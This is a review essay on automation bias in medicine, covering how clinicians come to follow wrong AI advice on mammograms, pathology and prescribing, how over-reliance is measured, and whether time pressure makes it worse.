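# Reducing over-reliance on AI in medical work, and whether the measures hold under time pressure

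## What automation bias is and how it arises in medical work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It now matters in hospitals too, because clinicians increasingly use software that marks scans, scores risks, checks prescriptions and answers questions. Much of the software's advice is right, but when it is wrong, automation bias can lead clinicians to accept it even when they might well have reached the right answer alone.

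A radiologist notices a faint density on a breast-screening image and considers calling the woman back for more tests. The AI has not marked it. The radiologist looks again and decides it is normal tissue, but it turns out to be a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this situation. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancer cases that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The test set deliberately included a high proportion of AI errors, so these figures are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in a real screening service.

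### The basic terms

The radiologist in the example made an omission error, which is missing something because the AI did not flag it. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because the AI advised it, such as withholding a safe drug after a false alert. Over-reliance covers both errors and means following AI advice that is wrong. Researchers measure it as the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the clinician followed that advice.

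Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms after a first reading by either an AI or a colleague. The second readers dismissed thirteen correct AI marks. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were also about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a human. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Under-reliance may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who had access to it. They may have dismissed good suggestions or asked poor questions,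 but the trial did not measure which.

Anchoring is the tendency to be pulled towards the first figure or answer one sees. A doctor who reads "70% risk of sepsis" before examining a patient may settle on 50%, where the examination alone would have suggested 20%. This can happen even when the doctor has little trust in the software, and it can also happen with figures from other sources. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. So part of what is called automation bias is probably just how people take advice when they are unsure.

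### How AI advice reaches clinicians

In radiology, the advice usually takes the form of marks on the image. The AI in the mammography experiment outlined suspicious regions and scored each up to 100, showing only those that scored 10 or more. A reader can check a mark fairly easily by looking at the spot, but has no mark to check where the AI has missed something. Checking several marks also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

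Risk models on hospital wards raise an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes two familiar reactions to these systems. A nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts dismisses the next one by reflex, while a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. The same model can easily produce both. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside validation cited by Sánchez found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

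Prescribing alerts appear as a doctor enters an order and warn of problems such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Language models, the newest of these forms, give a diagnosis or a plan in ordinary prose. Sánchez suggests that this makes their answers harder to check, because judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that a fluent, coherent answer leads clinicians to put less effort into finding an alternative.

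In all these settings, the clinician's job shifts from making a judgement to reviewing one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that this arrangement rests on the assumption that people review effectively and consistently. Earlier research on pilots gave reasons to doubt that assumption.

### From aviation to prescribing

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka worked with NASA on the effects of cockpit automation. In one experiment from her final report, *Automation*, 80 students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

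The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. This makes automation bias awkward to deal with, because removing the aid would have prevented the new errors but lowered overall performance.

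Evidence from medicine followed in the 2000s. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave a particularly clear demonstration of the bias in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. A third of the scenarios had no alerts, a third had an alert that correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and the rest had a false alert about a safe medicine but none about the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate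 but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Student missed the dangerous medicine | Student withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% of scenarios | 7.4% of scenarios |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students working without alerts missed the danger about half the time, so the software's failure to alert them accounts for only roughly 29 percentage points of the 77.8%. The equivalent gap for commission errors is about 57 points. Students also under-relied on the software, overriding a correct alert and prescribing the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios. The students had little practice in prescribing and were working in a simulation where mistakes hurt nobody, so the rates for experienced doctors could be quite different.

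### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort where they can. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, point out that people generally find a shortcut worth adopting if it gives the right answer most of the time. Tired clinicians on understaffed wards have even more reason to take it. The habit is sensible on average, but it fails when the advice is wrong, and clinicians can't easily tell in advance when that will be.

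Experience strengthens the habit. Each time a clinician checks the advice and finds it correct, checking seems a little less worthwhile. Janhonen and colleagues call this "learned carelessness" and argue that expertise gives no special protection against it. Over-reliance does not seem to require a high opinion of the machine. Skitka's students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. However, the students who thought wrong instructions were more common made fewer errors.

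Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. AI can also steer attention within a single task. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements and found that, with AI support, they spent more time looking at the regions the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie reported in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This often helps, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that detection improved in the same experiment. But it becomes dangerous when the cancer lies somewhere the AI has not marked.

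Another explanation is that people hand over part of the responsibility to the aid. Students in Skitka's study who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questionnaire after the session, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. A similar effect occurs when people work in groups. In an experiment that Skitka cites, members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a monitoring task as they did alone.

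In the last mechanism, people open all the information that would reveal the machine's mistake and follow the machine anyway. Lyell and colleagues describe this as "looking but not seeing". The mammography experiment may include an example. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times per second, against 0.47 without AI, a drop of about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the misses to reduced search effort. They may be right, since an average over the whole image could hide a bigger drop at the cancer itself. But some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and did not take it in, in which case making clinicians open the evidence will not always be enough.

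Researchers have not settled how much each mechanism contributes, or when.

### Why a better system's errors can be harder to catch

Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so making AI more accurate has a drawback as a remedy. A clinician who reads 50 cases a day with an AI that errs once in ten cases sees about five errors a day and stays alert to them. If the AI errs once in 500 cases, the same clinician meets one error every ten working days, after hundreds of checks that found nothing.

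Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as disease becomes rarer. He was talking about cancers, but readers could well miss rare AI errors for the same reason, even if they don't trust the AI too much. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

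A more accurate AI can still be better for patients, even if clinicians follow a larger share of its errors. If an AI errs in 10% of cases and clinicians follow 30% of those errors, the result is three wrong decisions per 100 cases. If a newer version errs in 2% of cases and clinicians follow 60% of those errors, the result is 1.2 wrong decisions per 100 cases.

### Time stress and the families of remedies

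Busy clinical work adds time stress, an umbrella term for four conditions:

- A deadline on a single case limits how long the clinician can spend checking it.
- High case volume sets no limit on any one case but wears down attention over a session.
- An interruption breaks off a task that the clinician must later pick up again.
- Multitasking means handling several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did.

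AHRQ states that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or high workload. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, adds the end of a shift as a risk. These conditions do not necessarily act alike. Lyell and colleagues tested interruptions directly. In some scenarios, they interrupted students who were reading drug information and asked them for a dose calculation that required remembering three facts. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine almost exactly as often with the interruption as without it. The interruption was mild, since the half-finished order was still on the screen afterwards and students had ample time to resume it. The researchers thought that more demanding competing work in a real clinic might have a different effect.

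A debiasing measure is any change to display, workflow, training or responsibility that aims to reduce over-reliance. Some measures make clinicians record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, or add a step that makes them think before accepting it, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Others bring in a second clinician or a second AI. Designers can also show how confident the AI is, withhold doubtful advice or add an explanation such as a heatmap. The remaining measures are training, warnings and holding people accountable for their decisions. Several of these ideas are old. Skitka's group tried adding a second crew member, teaching people about automation bias, and printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Lyell and colleagues reviewed such efforts in 2017 and wrote that the efforts had met with little success.

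## How to measure over-reliance before choosing a remedy

A hospital that wants to reduce over-reliance first needs to know how often its clinicians follow wrong AI advice now. Researchers calculate this rate in several ways, which can give 6% or 50% for the same set of answers. Anyone comparing remedies across studies has to check the denominator of each percentage.

### Counting changed answers

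The most direct method is to record a clinician's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. Researchers call it a negative consultation when the clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and a positive consultation when the clinician changes a wrong answer to a correct one after correct advice.

Some researchers collect clinicians' answers with and without AI in one sitting. Others have clinicians read the same cases twice, some weeks apart, first alone and then with the AI. The gap makes it harder to remember the first answer, but clinicians sometimes change their answers on a second reading even without AI. Unless a comparison group does the second reading without AI, researchers may blame the AI for changes that would have happened anyway.

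Suppose clinicians judge 200 cases and the AI is wrong in 40 of them. Working alone, they get 30 of those 40 right. After seeing the AI's advice, they switch to its wrong answer in 12 of the 30. They get the other ten wrong on their own, and in eight of those their final answer is the same wrong answer the AI gave.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations among all cases | 12 / 200 | 6% |
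| Negative consultations among wrong-AI cases | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| Negative consultations among wrong-AI cases with a correct first answer | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| Over-reliance: final answer matches the wrong advice | 20 / 40 | 50% |

Published figures differ in the same way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported a negative consultation rate of 7% among 28 pathology staff who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* reported automation bias in 36% of cases among six breast radiologists. The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show that the radiologists were five times as easy to mislead. The 7% is 38 negative consultations out of all 560 assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right and a negative consultation was impossible. The 36% covers only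 cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the pathology assessments, the negative consultation rate among those would have been 34%.

When testing a remedy, it is better to measure over-reliance as a share of the cases where the AI was wrong, because adding easy cases with correct advice does not dilute that figure. Over-reliance as a share of all cases is closer to what a hospital manager wants to know, which is how many patients are affected. But that figure applies in the clinic only if the AI errs as often there as it did in the test.

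Over-reliance is also a flawed measure, because it counts every final answer that matches the AI's wrong one, including those the clinician would have given anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure how often clinicians would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could not see them in 120 consultations chosen at random.

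When the doctors could see a wrong AI suggestion, their leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their leading diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The cases were difficult, and the same symptoms presumably misled both the doctors and the software. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to account for only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and with so few cases the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points. The same 29 matches are 21% of all 140 consultations with visible advice.

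### Weight of advice

Many medical judgements are numbers, such as a risk or a dose, and a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The AI's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, which means the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's figure.

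The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1. A pathologist who reacts against the advice and drops to 15% scores −0.25, while one who overshoots to 50% scores 1.5. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to leave the case out. If the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large score. Someone who goes from 38% to 44% after advice of 40% scores 3, and a few cases like that can distort an average.

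Many researchers deal with this by counting values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can mask the true extent of anchoring. The version they used divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is again 0.5. But it ignores direction, so a pathologist who reacts to advice of 40% by dropping from 20% to zero scores 0.33, the same as one who moves a third of the way towards the advice.

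Researchers can also fit one equation across all the cases to predict the final answer from the first estimate and the advice. This avoids dividing by small gaps between the two. However, the clinician and the AI have usually examined the same image, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, making it hard to tell which of them drove the final answer.

Whether a weight of 0.5 is too high depends on how good the advice is. If two estimates are equally good and independent, it is sensible to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI moved 54%. Neither figure shows over-reliance by itself. Researchers need to report the weight separately for right and wrong advice, since a good remedy would lower it for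 wrong advice and leave it unchanged for right advice.

The weight also doesn't show whether the decision changed. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true share is 20%, the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% changed a correct decision to a wrong one, which is a negative consultation. A colleague who moves from 40% to 50% on advice of 60% has the same weight of 0.5, but both estimates are above the threshold, so the decision stays the same.

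### Under-reliance and overall accuracy

The easiest way to eliminate over-reliance is to get clinicians to ignore the AI. This would produce a perfect score on every measure of over-reliance but could leave patients worse off.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones. Clinicians follow 60 of the wrong answers and reject 45 of the right ones, and each of these choices leads to an error, making 105 in total. A remedy that makes them more suspicious halves over-reliance, from 60 wrong answers followed to 30. But they now reject 90 right answers, so total errors rise to 120.

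Measuring only over-reliance misses under-reliance, which is common enough to matter in practice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong first answer in only 8%.

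Overall accuracy isn't enough to measure over-reliance either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at any error rate, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about three-quarters of cases. A hospital's accuracy could rise even while its staff followed many of the AI's mistakes. The fall was twice as large among students, at 9.6 points, so an average can also hide a group that needs more protection.

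It also matters which errors clinicians make, because few patients would regard a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equal mistakes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, their sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. Their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, even though they missed 23 more cancers.

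Even the 23 is a net figure. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. If the gains and losses had been equal, sensitivity would not have changed, but counting the changes in each direction would still have revealed them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a warning that AI may influence readers in ways that sensitivity, specificity and reading time do not capture, and offsetting changes like these are one example.

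### Two mammography experiments

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

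| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the AI was wrong. The least experienced were also the most easily pushed towards a rating that was too high.

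These gaps of 37 to 60 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the help given by right advice, though they are often read as the harm alone. The radiologists always had a suggestion in front of them, so the experiment did not measure how well they would have done without one. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right unaided, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right advice raised it by about 20. The researchers also invented the suggestions instead of using real AI software, which might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

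Taib and colleagues' experiment, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, deals with both problems. It used the real errors of a commercial AI, and its readers had first read every case unaided. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% (see the opening section), so a typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six.

The other kind of AI error had the opposite result. The test included 14 healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of them without AI and 39% with it. It seems strange at first that they did better with wrong advice than with none.

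One of these cases, shown by AuntMinnie, suggests an explanation. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may well have reassured them. The experiment displayed any mark scoring 10 or more, so the AI's result counted as a false alarm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who used software from the same company, treated a mammogram as positive only if it scored 40 or more. By that standard, the AI would have been right about this woman. Researchers have to decide which scores count as wrong advice before they can measure over-reliance on a system that gives scores.

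The whole pattern could also have arisen because readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first and with AI second, so this reluctance would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women with AI, which is what happened. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order and saw the same pattern. I doubt reluctance could account for all of a fall as large as 32 points, but a group that read twice without AI would have shown how much it contributed.

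The eye-tracking results somewhat support the idea that readers searched less, and not only on the missed cancers. On the false alarms, eye pauses shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze did not change when the AI was right. But the differences are small, and eye movements are a poor substitute for counting errors. The radiologists Gommers and colleagues tracked also looked less at most of the breast, yet they detected cancer more accurately.

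### How far the results carry over to a clinic

The AI was wrong in 30% of the main set of cases in the 2023 experiment and in 47% of cases in the 2026 one. Such high rates make sense in an experiment, because if the AI erred in only 2% of cases, each reader would have to read about 700 mammograms to see 14 errors. But the high rate probably affects how people behave. Readers who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would make the experiments understate over-reliance. Readers may also take less care than usual because no patient depends on the answer, which would make the experiments overstate it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

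A high proportion of cancers also changes how radiologists behave. Two-thirds of the mammograms in the 2026 experiment showed cancer, whereas ordinary reading in a large Swedish trial reviewed by Sánchez found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their radiologists with those who had originally read the same images during routine screening. The original readers had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%, against 81% and 67% for the study radiologists without AI. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to recall more women. That is plausible, but the results may also differ because the two groups were different people and the study radiologists did not have the earlier images or medical histories.

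The sample was also small. Ten people reading 14 missed cancers can show that a large effect exists, but they are too few to estimate its size precisely. The readers had little experience with AI, and the software came from a single company.

Having more readers does not help much in identifying which doctors need help if each reader sees only a few errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists eight chest X-rays each, with wrong advice on two of them. They classed 28% of the radiologists as "susceptible" because they got both of those cases wrong, while another 28% got both right. These figures are close to what chance would produce. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case wrong, about 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right. Two cases per person are therefore far too few to tell which radiologists are more susceptible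 than others.

Experiments with inflated error rates and artificial conditions can still help a hospital choose a remedy. The hospital can give one group of clinicians the remedy and another the ordinary display, using the same cases and the same AI errors. The inflated rates and artificial conditions then affect both groups, so the difference between them is still informative, even if neither group's error rate would match the one on a real ward.

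### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raise a more basic objection. People make more mistakes when they receive false information, whatever the source. If doctors do worse after wrong AI advice, the cause may be the ordinary effect of misinformation rather than any special deference to machines.

Most of the experiments above cannot show whether a colleague's wrong opinion would have misled doctors just as badly as the AI's. Cusacovich and colleagues had a group that saw no advice, which shows only how often doctors would have made the same mistake alone. A trial of AI-trained physicians that Sánchez reviews has the same limitation, because it compared flawed AI suggestions with unaltered ones.

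A study of over-reliance needs a control group that receives the same wrong advice from a source other than an AI. Suppose doctors get 20% of cases wrong with no advice, 45% wrong with bad advice from a colleague, and 50% wrong with the identical advice from an AI. The bad advice itself would account for 25 points of the increase in errors, and only the other five would be due to the advice coming from an AI.

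The experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the opening section, comes closest. The same wrong advice did about equal harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, both for the radiologists and for 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no detectable difference to their diagnoses. Other evidence is consistent with this. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) found that radiologists can overlook breast cancers when they have earlier diagnostic information about the case. In the double-reading study by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, radiologists were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a colleague.

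So the objection is strong, at least for advice that states a wrong answer. But a label on eight X-rays is a poor substitute for working with an AI, because it cannot produce the carelessness that may develop when real software is right hundreds of times before it fails. A better test would let doctors work with each source long enough to learn how reliable it is before the errors begin.

The objection also applies less well to omission errors. When the AI misses a cancer, it makes no false statement on the screen. A reader who knows that the software marks suspicious areas could still take an unmarked image to mean there is nothing to find, and might do the same if a colleague had left it unmarked. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same unmarked images and telling one group that an AI had checked them and the other that a radiologist had.

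The right remedy for a hospital depends on whether bad advice misleads doctors more when it comes from AI than when it comes from a person. If it misleads them equally whatever its source, warning them about the failings of AI will probably achieve little, and replacing the AI with a human adviser who errs just as often won't help either. Getting doctors to commit to their own view before they hear anyone else's would be more promising.

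## What time stress does to reliance on AI

The most direct test with medical staff is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the source of the 7% rate of negative consultations in the previous section. Time pressure did not increase that rate, even though it left participants less time to check the AI's advice. They did seem to rely on the AI a little more under time pressure.

### A countdown in the pathology lab

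The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real system that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the rest.

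In each round, ten of the images came with a 10-second countdown. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report that they first calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds. People in a pilot test found this too short, so they allowed ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in the pilot. A bar at the top of the screen reddened as time ran out, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time had gone. Participants could still answer late, so the countdown mainly limited how long they could look at the image.

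| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average reliance score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Model weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Model weight on the person's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average error in the negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

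The countdown raised the average error by 1.7 percentage points without AI, a barely statistically significant increase, and by 0.5 points with AI. The AI may have partly made up for the lost time, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the countdown, which is too few to rule out a difference. If the answers were independent of each other, the true rate under the countdown could plausibly be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. This experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 11%, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

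The reliance score, the version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, did rise by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.017). The increase was modest, from 0.48 to 0.54. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, the pathologist's final estimate would be about 29.6% at the lower score and 30.8% at the higher one.

Even this increase may be partly unrelated to the AI. The score ignores direction, so it counts any change between the two rounds as a response to the advice. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's figure is 50%, and the pathologist ignores it. If their second estimate, two weeks later, is four points above or below the first, their score is 0.20 or 0.14, an average of 0.17. If hurrying makes their estimates less consistent, so that the second is eight points away from the first, the average rises to 0.31 without any influence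 from the AI.

Time pressure could also shift the model weights by making pathologists' first estimates less dependable. A less dependable estimate gets less weight in the equation, and the AI can get more because it is judging the same tissue. But average errors without AI grew by only about 13% under the countdown, so this probably explains only some of the increase in reliance. Including a group that made both rounds of estimates without AI would have shown how much it explains.

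Such a group would also have helped with the negative consultations. A pathologist who estimates 24% in the first round and 26% in the second has crossed the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. If the true figure is below 25% and the AI's estimate is above it, the change counts as a negative consultation, even though people's estimates often vary by two points.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but the researchers left the countdown out of that analysis, so it does not show whether this holds when time is short.

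### Whether the errors became more severe

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but did not change how often it occurred. In the negative consultations, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. They add that this 8.4-point gap is much larger than the general harm from hurrying.

However, each average rests on 19 cases, and the cases vary enormously. The standard deviations are 17.4 and 20.7 points. Treating the cases as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 6.2 points:

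√(17.4² / 19 + 20.7² / 19) ≈ 6.2

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 21 points. That range is probably too narrow, because the cases are not really independent. Several may come from the same person or image, and a single image on which the AI was very wrong could account for much of the difference.

The researchers' explanation is that hurried participants gave the AI's wrong advice more weight. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives reliance scores for the negative consultations alone, which were 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. By the same rough calculation, the standard error of that 0.07 difference is about 0.09. The explanation is reasonable, but these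 38 cases do little to support it.

It is also unclear how much the extra severity would matter to a patient. Once an estimate has wrongly crossed the threshold, the laboratory runs the sequencing test on a sample with too few tumour cells, whether the estimate was out by 19 points or 28. The size of an error would matter much more for a drug dose.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's own mistake

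Negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one, leave out every case in which the clinician was wrong from the start. In some of these, the AI makes the same mistake and appears to confirm the clinician's answer, which researchers call false confirmation. For example, a pathologist estimates 35%, the AI estimates 38%, and the correct figure is 20%. The pathologist now has less reason to look again.

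*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* appears to use the same data, as the participants and design match. It examines cases in which a person's first and final estimates were both more than five points from the truth. When the AI's wrong figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and erred in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the person's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, its weight was 0.43 and that of the first estimate was 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI roughly agreed with them, at 3.9 on a five-point scale against 3.2. This suggests that agreement made people accept the AI's figure more readily, but the researchers applied stricter filters to the first group than to the second, so the two are not entirely comparable.

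They also concluded that time pressure weakened this confirmation bias, the opposite of what they had expected. They based this on how far people's final answers stayed from the AI's figure. For each extra point between a person's first estimate and the AI's figure, the final answer stayed 0.65 points further from the AI's figure without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

But people with no confirmation bias could produce those numbers. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the advice leaves 65% of the gap, whether the advice is close or distant. If the countdown makes them move 44% of the way, they leave 56%. The fall from 0.65 to 0.56 may therefore be the same small increase in reliance, expressed as the share of the gap that remains. The researchers compared close advice with distant advice because they recognised that fixed weights could produce the basic pattern.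 They did not repeat that comparison with and without the countdown, so it is still unclear whether time pressure makes false confirmation better or worse.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference, since their average confidence with AI was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Asking hospital staff whether they are less sure of their AI-assisted decisions on busy days may therefore reveal little about how they use the advice.

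### Why laboratory experiments disagree

Psychologists studied time pressure and automation outside medicine well before this, with conflicting results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened their results when it was not.

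*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up to earlier work, describes how time pressure might help. In the earlier work, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very good aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. The follow-up found that this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

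Rosbach and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that people can instead rely on automation less when time is short. In another experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-rays of bags, with either five or ten seconds for each bag. For half of the bags, participants first saw a red or green signal from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Those with five seconds were less accurate, at 84% against 90%, but their reliance on the aid was not detectably different.

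The quality of the aid probably explains some of the disagreement. The luggage screeners got 88% of bags right without help, so they had little to gain from following an aid that was right less often than they were. Rieger and colleagues make this point, and add that the earlier experiments put people under much stronger time pressure. By the same reasoning, a mediocre AI in a hospital might be worth following for a new doctor in a hurry, but not for a specialist with the same deadline.

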